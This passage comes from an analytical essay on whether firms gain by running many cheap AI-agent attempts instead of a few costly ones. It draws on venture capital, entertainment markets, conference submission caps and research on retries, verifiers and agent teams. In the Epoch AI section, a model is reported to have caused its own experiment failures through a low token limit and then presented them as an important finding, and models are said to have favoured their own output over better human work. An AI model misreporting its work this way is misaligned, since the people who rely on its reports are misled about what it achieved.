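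Whether the firm can run 2,500 projects depends on how much staff time each early check takes. If a person needs 12 minutes to set the goal and judge the first result, 2,500 projects take 500 hours, which leaves an hour for each of the 500 survivors. If that work takes an hour and each survivor needs another hour, the firm can start only 833 projects before it runs out of staff time, fewer than it could run with no early check. Dropping failures early saves money in both cases, but staff time was already a tighter limit on Plan B than money.

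Venture investors face the same limit. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who are bringing AI into the industry and found that AI speeds up the search for deals and the background checks, while people still make the final decision to invest.

### Founders and agents

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that a start-up has a founder. When an investor gives up a board seat, the founder still works on the company full time, perhaps 2,000 hours a year, and stands to lose savings and reputation if it fails. The founder usually owns a large share too. In the example with a $4 million first round and a 20% chance of passing, the investor takes two thirds of the company and the founder keeps one third.

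An agent owns nothing and has no savings at risk. If the one employee responsible for a project stops looking at it, there may be no person left to notice if it goes wrong. The years after 2006 therefore show what happens when a project loses its outside supervisor but keeps a highly motivated one inside. We can learn very little from them about projects that get one hour of human attention in total.

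A rejected founder can also go to another investor. If one venture firm drops a good startup by mistake, a rival may fund it, and the economy still benefits. When a company drops an internal project, usually nobody else evaluates it, so the company should worry more about mistaken rejections than an investor does. The company also can't assume, as an investor usually can, that it will lose no more than its stake.

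In other ways, agents are easier to drop than startups. Founders have good reasons to keep a failing company alive and to present its results favourably, and an investor may see only what they choose to report. A firm can stop its own agent at once, read the full record of what it did and restart it later from the same point. The venture capital precedent therefore supports the premise that failures should be dropped early, and the case may be stronger for agents. But it gives almost no support to the premise that projects need little supervision.

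Polsia already sells something close to Plan B, an AI "co-founder" meant to build and run a whole company by itself (Garfinkle, 2026, *The one-person unicorn*). Customers pay $50 a month and Polsia takes 20% of their revenue, according to Mixergy's interview with the founder, *This AI generates $689K*. The founder, who had no employees, reported annualized sales of almost $800,000 less than two months after launch. About 1,300 subscriptions would produce that much even if no customer's business earned anything, so the figure is evidence of demand for cheap attempts but not that the attempts succeed.

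### Start-ups since ChatGPT

Several studies find that generative AI has led people to start more companies, and smaller ones. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found 20% more start-up formation in industries more exposed to the technology, with smaller entrants. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used records of more than 12 million new Chinese firms to compare small areas that had produced AI patents before 2020 with others in the same city that had not. After the release of ChatGPT, the areas with patents gained about 51,000 extra firms per quarter in total, or 6% of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, while the number of new large firms fell. Even experienced founders started smaller companies than before.

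*How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that launches increased and the time to launch fell more in product categories that use generative AI heavily. The effect on launches was larger for founders without management experience, and the effect on the chance of getting venture funding was larger for founders with technical backgrounds.

More attempts have not clearly produced more top results for the people making them. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studied about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new digital products. Launches rose by 40% from 2022 to 2023. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. Yet the teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, with the largest gains among teams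 of five or more.

A daily top ten has only ten places, so a surge in launches lowers the average odds of getting one, whatever the quality. Larger teams may also find it easier to gather votes. Even so, if a cheap attempt by one person were nearly as good as a team's, the surge in solo launches should have given solo founders more of those places, but they got fewer. About 97% of solo products launched after ChatGPT had no update within a year, up from 95.1% before. Kim and colleagues read this as a sign of experimentation, but the figure was already so high that it is a poor way to tell deliberate tests from neglected products.

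### Small bets and giant rounds

Investors have responded somewhat as they did after 2006. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that American venture capital shifted towards smaller, more frequent investments after ChatGPT. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's article on the research, *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, investors concentrated in the most affected industries make about 8% more investments, and their first rounds are about 12% smaller. Both changes are smaller than those that followed cloud computing.

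American companies are also raising first venture rounds at a record pace. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) estimates that 5,674 did so in the first half of 2026, which would mean more than 10,000 for the full year. Even PitchBook's earlier full-year projection of just over 7,000, reported in GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026), would be a record.

Deals of $100 million or more, however, took 87.5% of the $412.7 billion that American start-ups raised in the first half of 2026. The share going to smaller deals fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5%, but the dollar amounts suggest that investors have not retreated from them. The PitchBook-NVCA figures imply that deals under $100 million brought in about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. The giant rounds added to a fairly steady flow of smaller ones, and many of the largest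 went to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the models that make other start-ups cheap.

The behaviour of particular investors provides better counter-evidence. Riccio's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* found that the number of early-stage deals involving 15 leading venture firms fell by 22.5% over a year, while the amount invested stayed about the same. New funds that specialised in small early bets entered the market after 2006, but only 81 first-time funds closed their fundraising in the first three quarters of 2026, on pace for the lowest annual count in a decade, according to the American venture industry's trade association (NVCA, 2026). The number of venture deals worldwide fell by 23% over the same three quarters (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). So only some investors have shifted towards making many small bets.

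Building a product is also only part of the cost of a business. In *The Magpie Problem*, an essay in favour of running several ventures at once, the founder Herse warns that sales, marketing and customer support have not become cheaper as fast as development has, and that each product adds more of this work. In the model's terms, AI has cut X much more than Y.

That makes it important to hold back money for the second stage. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz made more than 300 seed and Series A investments, the earliest kinds, between the start of 2024 and November 2025. But GamesBeat points out that even a $10 million investment that returned 50 times its cost would bring in only about 3% of the $15 billion in funds that Andreessen Horowitz has closed this year. For an investor that large, much of the value of an early deal is the chance to put far more into the company later. Plan B,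 by contrast, spends its whole budget on first attempts. If two of its thousand projects are hits, the firm running them will need money and people from outside that budget to develop them.

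## Cheap production and scarce attention in film, music, apps and research

A good product can still fail because nobody hears of it. In film, music and publishing, it has long cost money to promote a product as well as to make it. The case for Plan B, however, rests on the assumption that agent work is most of the cost of an attempt.

If production is a share s of the cost of an attempt and becomes g times cheaper, the same budget buys

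1 / (s/g + 1 − s)

times as many attempts. Suppose a $20,000 project spends half its money on production and half on advertising. If agents make production 100 times cheaper, the project still costs $10,100, so $200,000 pays for about 20 projects instead of 10. Free production would not do noticeably better. Agents are about two thirds of the cost of Plan B, so even free agents would make an attempt only three times cheaper. Any advertising would reduce that further.

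### Why studios cannot pick their hits

The economist Richard Caves calls the unknown demand for a new film, record or book the "nobody knows" principle, after a remark by the screenwriter William Goldman. Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology* describes it as the central uncertainty behind both flops and blockbusters. In *Creative industries*, Caves writes that a producer remains highly unsure whether consumers will approve until it has spent all the money. *Contracts Between Art and Commerce* (Caves, 2003) also lists sunk costs, which a studio cannot recover from a flop, among the basic traits of these industries.

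The option to abandon a project is worth much less when information about its likely success arrives late. A studio can drop a weak script cheaply, but it can tell little from a script about whether audiences will like the film. By the time audiences have seen the film, the studio has already spent the money it could have saved by abandoning it.

De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, studied 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. The average film took $17 million at the North American box office, in 1982–84 dollars, but the median was only $6.9 million. Assuming studios keep half of ticket sales, the median film lost $3.8 million and only about the top 22% recovered their production budgets in cinemas. This calculation leaves out promotion costs, which would increase the losses, and video, television and foreign sales, which would reduce them.

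Above $40 million, revenues followed a fat tail with an index of 1.91. An index below 2 means the variance is infinite, so a few extreme films can overturn any estimate of the spread based on past films. With this index, a film that reaches $40 million has a 4.6% chance of reaching $200 million. De Vany and Walls also tried to predict profits from a film's stars, genre, rating, year and whether it was a sequel, but these together explained only 12% of the variation. Walls again rejected the normal distribution in a later paper, *General stable models of the rate of return to Hollywood films*.

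An index of 1.91 is well below 3, the dividing line in the Bing model, but it doesn't by itself favor making many small films, because the expensive films had the fatter tail. Films with stars had a median budget of $22.8 million and an index of 1.72, compared with $9.7 million and 2.26 for films without stars. Among films that had earned $40 million, those with a star had a 6.3% chance of reaching $200 million, compared with 2.6% for those without. A firm that sees a fat tail among its $20,000 projects therefore can't assume that its $200 projects will have one too.

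De Vany and Walls say the proper comparison is between n films costing Z each and one film costing n × Z. Their data only partly allow that comparison. Films with stars grossed 2.13 times their budgets on average and films without stars 1.80 times, where 2 is roughly break-even. The highest multiples came from tiny productions. *The Brothers McMullen* grossed 417 times its production cost and *El Mariachi* 292 times. But *The Brothers McMullen* made only about $3 million in gross profit, and a studio could not have earned the same multiple by spending a hundred times as much on it. The star films' higher average may partly reflect better scripts and wider releases, so it doesn't prove that stars are worth their fees.

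### Music after recording became cheap

Recorded music provides the clearest test of cheap production. Digital technology cut the costs of recording, promoting and distributing a song, and the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though the industry's revenue was collapsing. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) examines how much listeners gained from the extra songs.

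Online shops are usually valued for stocking obscure titles that physical shops have no room for, but this gain is limited because few people want most of those titles. Aguiar and Waldfogel add a second gain, from songs that nobody would have paid to make when costs were high. In their model, an investor estimates a song's revenue with some error and releases the song if the estimate exceeds the cost T. When the cost falls to T′, songs with estimates between T′ and T are also released. Some of these new songs become hits because the estimates are inaccurate; with perfect estimates, none would earn more than the least successful of the old songs.

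To measure this gain, Aguiar and Waldfogel needed to know which songs would have been missing. They scored each song's appeal by estimating how listeners choose between songs, using 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries. They then predicted the scores of that year's new American releases from facts such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the record label. They removed the two thirds of new songs with the lowest predicted appeal and calculated the loss to listeners. For comparison, they repeated the calculation, removing instead the two thirds that had turned out least popular.

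Losing the least promising songs would have cost American listeners $10.09 million, compared with $0.51 million for losing the least popular ones. So the extra attempts were worth nearly 20 times as much as they would have been if investors could have foreseen every song's success.

That ratio depends heavily on how well investors can predict a song's appeal. The researchers' forecasts explained about 32% of the variation in appeal. When they artificially improved the forecasts to explain 43%, the ratio fell to 7.6. A record company can listen to the song and the forecasting model could not, so the true ratio may well be below 20, although the model included the label's identity, which captures some of what the company knew. Aguiar and Waldfogel put the 2011 benefit from all the new songs made possible since digitization at only about $43 million, in a market with $7 billion of sales.

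Their cost estimates should be a bigger worry for a firm considering Plan B. They estimate that the cost of a release fell about 100-fold, from about $1,800 to $19, based on the revenue an investor could expect from the last song worth releasing rather than on studio bills. In their model, that fall only tripled the number of songs released, because each additional song was less promising than the one before. Plan B, by contrast, assumes that the firm can find a hundred times as many projects.

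Producers don't necessarily share in listeners' gains, because a new song takes many of its sales from other songs, which earns producers as a group little. But listeners did find the unlikely hits. Independent labels and new artists account for a growing share of bestsellers, according to earlier research that Aguiar and Waldfogel cite. Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, points to internet radio and online reviewers, which helped listeners discover music without traditional radio. Cheap recording would have helped much less if every song had still needed an expensive radio campaign.

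### The case for blockbusters

Anita Elberse, a professor at Harvard Business School, draws nearly the opposite lesson from entertainment. She found that successful executives bet very heavily on a handful of projects with top talent, according to Harvard Gazette's *The case for blockbusters* (2013). Her leading example is Alan Horn, who ran Warner Bros. and concentrated its money on a few "event" films a year, such as the Harry Potter series.

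Horn reasoned that studios have to draw people to the cinema, and that stars and special effects attract them. Harvard Magazine's *Anita Elberse on the big business of blockbusters* (2014) explains that such films also need large advertising budgets, so a studio can afford only a few. Suppose the public ignores any film with less than $30 million of advertising. A studio with $300 million can then launch at most ten films, even if agents make them for nothing. Splitting the money among a hundred films would give each only $3 million of advertising, too little for the public to notice any of them.

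Under Horn, Warner became the first studio to take more than $1 billion at the domestic box office for 11 years in a row. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a studio that spends enough can have high receipts and still lose money. Warner is also only one studio, and Elberse studied it because it had done well.

De Vany and Walls doubt that marketing can make a hit and think the audience decides. They found that a run of at least ten weeks was the factor most strongly associated with a film taking $50 million or more. But cinemas keep showing films that sell tickets, so a long run is partly a result of success. Their position is also partly compatible with the opposing one, since advertising can fill seats on the opening weekend before word of mouth takes over. About two thirds of the films had their best week at the start, so a studio has to pay for most of its campaign before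 it learns whether people like the film.

Elberse told The Independent that studios should fit smaller films around their event films. She said steady income from the event films lets a studio afford a risk such as *Gravity*, which cost $100 million.

### When each side is right

Producing in bulk costs less if a firm can see which products are promising before it pays to promote them. Suppose a label makes 1,000 songs for $200 each, and a proper campaign costs $10,000 per song. Promoting them all would bring the total to $10.2 million. If listeners on a streaming service reveal the 20 most promising songs first, the label can promote only those and spend $400,000 in total. Promotion then works like the second round of venture funding. Film studios usually have to promote cinema releases before audiences have seen them, so they can't wait to find out which ones are promising.

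Some firms already have an audience. Bing could show a new feature to millions of users without advertising it, which is one reason small bets worked so well in its experiments. The same goes for a retailer that changes its own website or a bank that builds software for its own staff. A firm entering a crowded market with an unknown product may have to spend more on getting attention than on all the agents' work.

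The benefit of making more products also depends on how many other firms do the same. For example, if customers divide their attention equally among 10,000 products, a firm that makes 10 of them gets 0.1% of the attention. If that firm alone raises its output to 1,000, its share rises to about 9%. If every firm multiplies its output by 100, its share stays at 0.1% and it has 990 more products to pay for. Holding back is still risky, because the firm's share would fall to 0.001% if it kept to 10 while the others expanded.

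Elberse's strategy makes most sense when promotion must come first, when it works only on a large scale, and when it can draw on known talent. Cheap attempts do better when products gain their first users without promotion and nobody can predict which ones will succeed.

### Podcasts, songs and apps made by AI

The podcast company Inception Point AI told *The Hollywood Reporter* in September 2025 that it was making about 3,000 episodes a week for $1 or less each, and that an episode made a profit, before overheads, if about 20 people listened. That implies about five cents of advertising revenue per listener.

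Overheads raise the number of listeners an episode needs to break even. The company had eight employees at the time. At the average American labour cost of $45.65 an hour, eight people working 40 hours a week cost about $14,600 a week, or $4.87 per episode. An episode then needs about 117 listeners to break even, and production is only about a sixth of its cost. That is still a very small audience, and a show about a rare illness or a small town's weather might well find it. The company can make money without a hit, provided its costs stay this low and other firms don't flood the same niches.

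On music services, production can far exceed demand. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 34% of all new uploads. Those tracks accounted for about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer considered up to 70% of that fraudulent, typically because bots play songs to collect royalties. Genuine listening to AI tracks may therefore have been as little as 0.15% of the total. Comparing uploads with listening is somewhat unfair to the new tracks, because total listening includes decades of older music and most new songs by people also get few listeners.

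App stores received many submissions even before coding agents became common. In 2024, Apple reviewed more than 7.7 million, including updates to existing apps, and rejected more than 1.9 million, about a quarter. It also charges most developers $99 a year. The fee may deter someone with a single casual idea, but it doesn't increase with the number of apps a developer submits.

### Research papers and the STOC conference

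On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Less than a day later, it withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That 0.4% withdrawal rate reflects only errors found in the first day, so it is a poor guide to how many remained. If an expert needed ten hours to check each manuscript, checking them all would take 7,220 hours, or more than three and a half years of one person's work.

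Conferences face this problem every year. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecasts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list STOC posted in early November had 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the 99 programme committee members would have about 50 reviews each, compared with 24 for 800 papers, though outside reviewers do some of them.

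The organisers expect AI to produce many mediocre papers. They also say that people can now use it to solve important open problems without understanding either the problem or the solution. Such an author can't answer questions after a talk, which defeats one purpose of a conference. Submissions to other conferences in the field have also grown quickly, by 50% at one and 66% at another in a single year. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR's organisers note that much of the field's growth came before AI tools were good enough to matter.

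STOC now allows each author to appear on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names, post their papers publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears on screen and explains the work in person. STOC treats papers without a video by November 16 as withdrawn. The list of 1,665 papers was made before that deadline, so fewer may be under review.

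The total exceeded the forecast despite the new rules, but the rules may still have worked, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. The organisers describe the whole set of rules as an experiment.

### Putting a price back on each attempt

When submitting a paper takes almost no effort, an author may as well submit everything. Under a cap of five, an author who wants to submit a sixth paper has to drop one of the first five. Suppose an author has 50 papers and knows that five have a 30% chance of acceptance and the other 45 only 2%. Without a cap, reviewers read all 50 and accept 2.4 on average. With the cap, the author submits the best five and reviewers accept 1.5 on average. The conference loses 0.9 good papers and saves 45 sets of reviews.

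That works because the author can tell which papers are better. If all 50 seem equally promising, each with a 4.8% chance of being good, a cap of five leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and cuts the expected number of good papers from 2.4 to 0.24. A cap suits research, where competent authors have some idea of which results are important, better than pop songs, where much of the value comes from hits that nobody expected.

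A fee has the same weakness, but it lets people with many good attempts pay to make them all. If acceptance is worth V to the submitter, preparing the submission costs c and the fee is F, it pays to submit when the chance of acceptance p satisfies

p × V > c + F

With V at $5,000 and c at $5, submitting is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.1%. A $100 fee raises the threshold to 2.1%. It also shuts out people who can't afford $100, however good their work is.

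STOC's video takes authors time to prepare, and it takes more for those who don't understand their papers. An author who knows the work might prepare the talk in four hours, while one who has only prompted a model might need 40 hours of study first. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thinks that faking the whole video with AI would be too expensive for now. That protection will weaken as video generation gets cheaper. He also worries that reviewers will judge non-native speakers of English by their talks, and that the cap will hurt students whose adviser is on many papers. The first worry has some basis, since STOC's instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

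ICLR ties its submission limits to reviewing capacity. An author may appear on at most 20 papers, only one of which may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. The computer-vision conference CVPR has a similar rule for 2027, with a general limit of 25. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors exceeded 20 papers the year before, so that limit affects very few people. The one-paper limit affects more. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from authors with several such papers. The rule could therefore have removed less than 8% of all submissions that year, which is small compared with a threefold increase, though the organisers expected the share to be much higher for 2027. The rule also gives qualified reviewers an incentive to sell or give away their names as co-authors, a risk that ICLR acknowledges.

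Filters reduce the work each review takes rather than the number of attempts. For its 2026 edition, STOC offered authors an AI tool, based on Google's Gemini model, that checked for mathematical mistakes before submission (STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback*). Such tools can help with correctness, which ICLR calls mostly objective, but much less with judging a result's importance. A filter also encourages repeated attempts if trying again is free. If it wrongly passes 5% of bad work and its errors are independent, somebody who submits 20 bad variations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, so a cheap filter usually needs a cap on attempts or a fee.

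A firm running Plan B could face such limits wherever it tries to publish or sell its results. If it finishes 1,000 products and its main sales channel accepts five, it has to choose the five itself. At 15 minutes per product, that takes 250 hours, or 25% of its staff time for the quarter.

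## Many cheap agents or one expensive agent on the same task

A firm can apply the logic of Plan B to a single task. It can have a weak agent try to fix a bug a hundred times and keep an attempt that works, instead of paying a strong agent to fix it once. This is a good test of the premise that winners are easy to recognise, because a hundred attempts are of little use to a firm that can't tell which one worked.

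If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100.

### What repeated attempts achieved in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models that are now long out of date up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs where a program can check each fix by running the project's own tests. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet,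 a much more expensive model, fixed 26.7% for $51.

These gains are large but far below what the formula predicts from the average success rate. With p at 15.9%, five attempts should fix 58% of the bugs and 250 should fix practically all. The formula fails here because some bugs are much harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance on half of its tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is 15%, but five attempts solve only 42% of the tasks, and no number of attempts will solve more than half. The gap was even wider for Gemma-2B, a very small model that solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems on the first attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve 86% after 10,000 attempts, but it solved 7.1%. Another family of small models solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

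Brown and his co-authors found that a different curve usually fits better. If c is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, then approximately

log c = a × k^b

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the problems. If we choose a and b to match the DeepSeek results for one attempt and for 250, the curve gives 27% for five attempts, close to the actual 29.6%. It also implies that another 250 attempts would raise the share from 56% to only about 61%.

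A firm therefore can't work out the value of retries from an average success rate. It has to run the agent several times on each task in a sample and count the tasks the agent never solves.

A small model with many attempts is sometimes, but not always, the better use of a fixed amount of computing. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one almost nine times the size of the other. The smaller model solved more problems in three mathematics sets, while the larger one almost always made better use of the computing on programming contests.

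### When the check makes mistakes

The 56% figure counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the tests, but many tasks have no such tests. On a set of mathematics problems with no automatic check, the small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 98.4% of the problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and his co-authors then tried two common ways of choosing an answer, which were taking the most frequent one and having a second model score them. The better result was 41.4%, barely above the 40.5% that these methods reached with 100 attempts. For more than half of the problems, the right answer was among the attempts but neither method chose it.

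Researchers call whatever decides if a result is good enough a verifier. It can be a person, a set of tests or another model. Suppose every right attempt passes the verifier, and so does a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 1% of attempts are right and 2% of the wrong ones pass, the chance that a passing answer is right is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0198), or about 34%, however many attempts are made. With 100 attempts, there is a 95% chance that something passes, but a firm that accepts the first passing answer gets a right one 32% of the time and a wrong one 63% of the time.

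The firm can improve the check or the agent. If a better check passes only 0.1% of wrong attempts, 91% of accepted answers are right. If the firm instead keeps its current check and switches to an agent that is right 20% of the time, 93% of accepted answers are right. So a better agent can substitute for a better check, which matters when nobody knows how to improve the check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on short programming exercises. They used each exercise's original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest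 model in the comparison, so no number of retries could close the gap.

In practice, the share of accepted answers that are right can fall as attempts increase, because the agent solves the easy tasks early and spends its later attempts on the hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task in one half and a 1% chance in the other half, and that the same 2% of its wrong answers pass. After one attempt at each task, 94% of accepted answers are right. If the firm keeps going until every task has an accepted answer, 66% are right.

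Stroebl and his co-authors also calculated the best number of attempts, giving a correct program a value of 1 and subtracting a penalty for accepting a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even though attempts were free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. At low penalties, some models benefited from many more attempts than others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

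Today's models would do far better on these exercises, so the figures for the best number of attempts are out of date. But the limit follows from arithmetic, and it applies to any model unless the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with software that checks formal mathematical proofs. With such a verifier, more attempts can only help, and a firm should keep making them as long as each is worth its cost.

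### Attempts that fail in the same way

Repeated attempts help less if they tend to make the same mistake. For a simple model of this, suppose that with probability r all k attempts share one fate, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of at least one success is then

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

If p is 10%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. If r is 50%, the firm still pays for 20 attempts but has only a 49% chance of at least one success, about what six or seven independent attempts would give.

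Using several different models helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies, so buying two of the best models is a poor way to get independent answers.

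The same overlap weakens a model that checks another model's work. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and the checking model accepts any answer that matches its own. When the agent is wrong, the checker is also wrong 30% of the time. If the two then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, 18% of wrong answers pass, and 85% of accepted answers are right. If they matched only at the chance rate of one third, 10% would pass and 91% would be right. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they used real models as judges, with each judge overestimating the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

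They compared different models, but a firm that retries a task usually runs the same one, which probably makes the problem worse. They cite earlier work by Wu and others, who found that the programs a model writes vary less than the programs it learned from, and that raising the randomness of its output did not fix this.

Agents also repeat ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes an agent that wrote 4,000 short research ideas. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its text was very similar to that of an earlier one, and only 200 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until hardly any were new. At that rate, a firm that asked one model for 1,000 project ideas might get only 50 to 200 different ones. Newer models may produce fewer duplicates, but a firm can easily measure this before it spends $200 on each idea. It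 can also vary the ideas by giving the agent different customer complaints or sales records each time. Harm from failures that share a cause is a separate and more serious problem.

### Work that has no clear test

A firm's projects often end in a report or a design, which no set of tests can check. The best recent evidence on such tasks comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own work and found that none passed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round, in which the two leading models at the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

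This work is hard to check. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Running the experiment ten times would not have helped a reader who didn't know to look at the token limit. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work.

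In the November 2026 round, Hong found that models doing research tasks relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A firm that wants the best of many attempts would therefore have to start the separate attempts itself and use a different judge, rather than leave both jobs to the agent. The same round also gives firms a reason not to choose a model by its benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

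Sometimes only a specialist can judge the work. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the expert reviewers had already spent months on the questions the agents tried to answer. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail. But it suggests how much expertise a reliable verdict on open-ended research can require.

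When a person has to check every attempt, the cost of a success is no longer c / p. It becomes

(c + v) / p

where c is the cost of an attempt and v is the cost of checking it. Suppose a weak agent costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a strong one costs $50 and succeeds 80% of the time. With free checking, a success costs $10 from the weak agent and $62.50 from the strong one. If each check takes 15 minutes of a specialist's time at $97.50 an hour, the figures are $254 and $93. The strong agent is then much cheaper, because it wastes less of the specialist's time.

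### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a task instead of repeating it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for the best and worst of four ways of organising a team.

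| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line computer work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinating agent combines the results. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide because the steps have to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three steps. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the building to separate agents, although only the building job was necessary, and used much of its budget on messages between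 them.

On average across all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They tended to do worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead remained. This is an average pattern, and the researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results on cases not used to fit it, though it picked the best arrangement 87% of the time. The agents used the best AI models of 2025 or older ones. As single agents improve, more tasks will pass the 45% mark, which would favour single agents if the pattern holds.

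In the worst-performing type of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without choosing between them. Retrying means making several attempts and keeping the best, so these poor results are not evidence against it. They do show how much of the value of retrying comes from choosing the best attempt.

Larger teams also cost more to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Beyond that size, each added agent also raised the cost of the others.

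### Expensive planners and cheap workers

A firm can use different models for different parts of a job. In July 2026, the coding-software company Cursor reported a test in which an expensive model divided up the work and cheap ones carried it out. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how large groups of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet, the original code or the tests that would grade them. After four hours, the four combinations of models passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all four eventually passed every test.

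The costs varied much more than the results. The job cost $10,565 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both roles and $1,339 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker. Workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second, leaving about $1,190 and $930 for planning. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from the workers, who used most of the tokens in every run. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixteenth of the price of Fable 5.2.

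A stronger planner did not save money. With Fable 5 planning for the same cheap workers, the job cost $2,234, according to figures The Decoder reported from Cursor's chart. Fable 5 used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but the workers used several times as many tokens. Running Fable 5 without a cheaper model cost $20,057, 15 times as much as the cheapest combination, though Cursor graded that run only informally.

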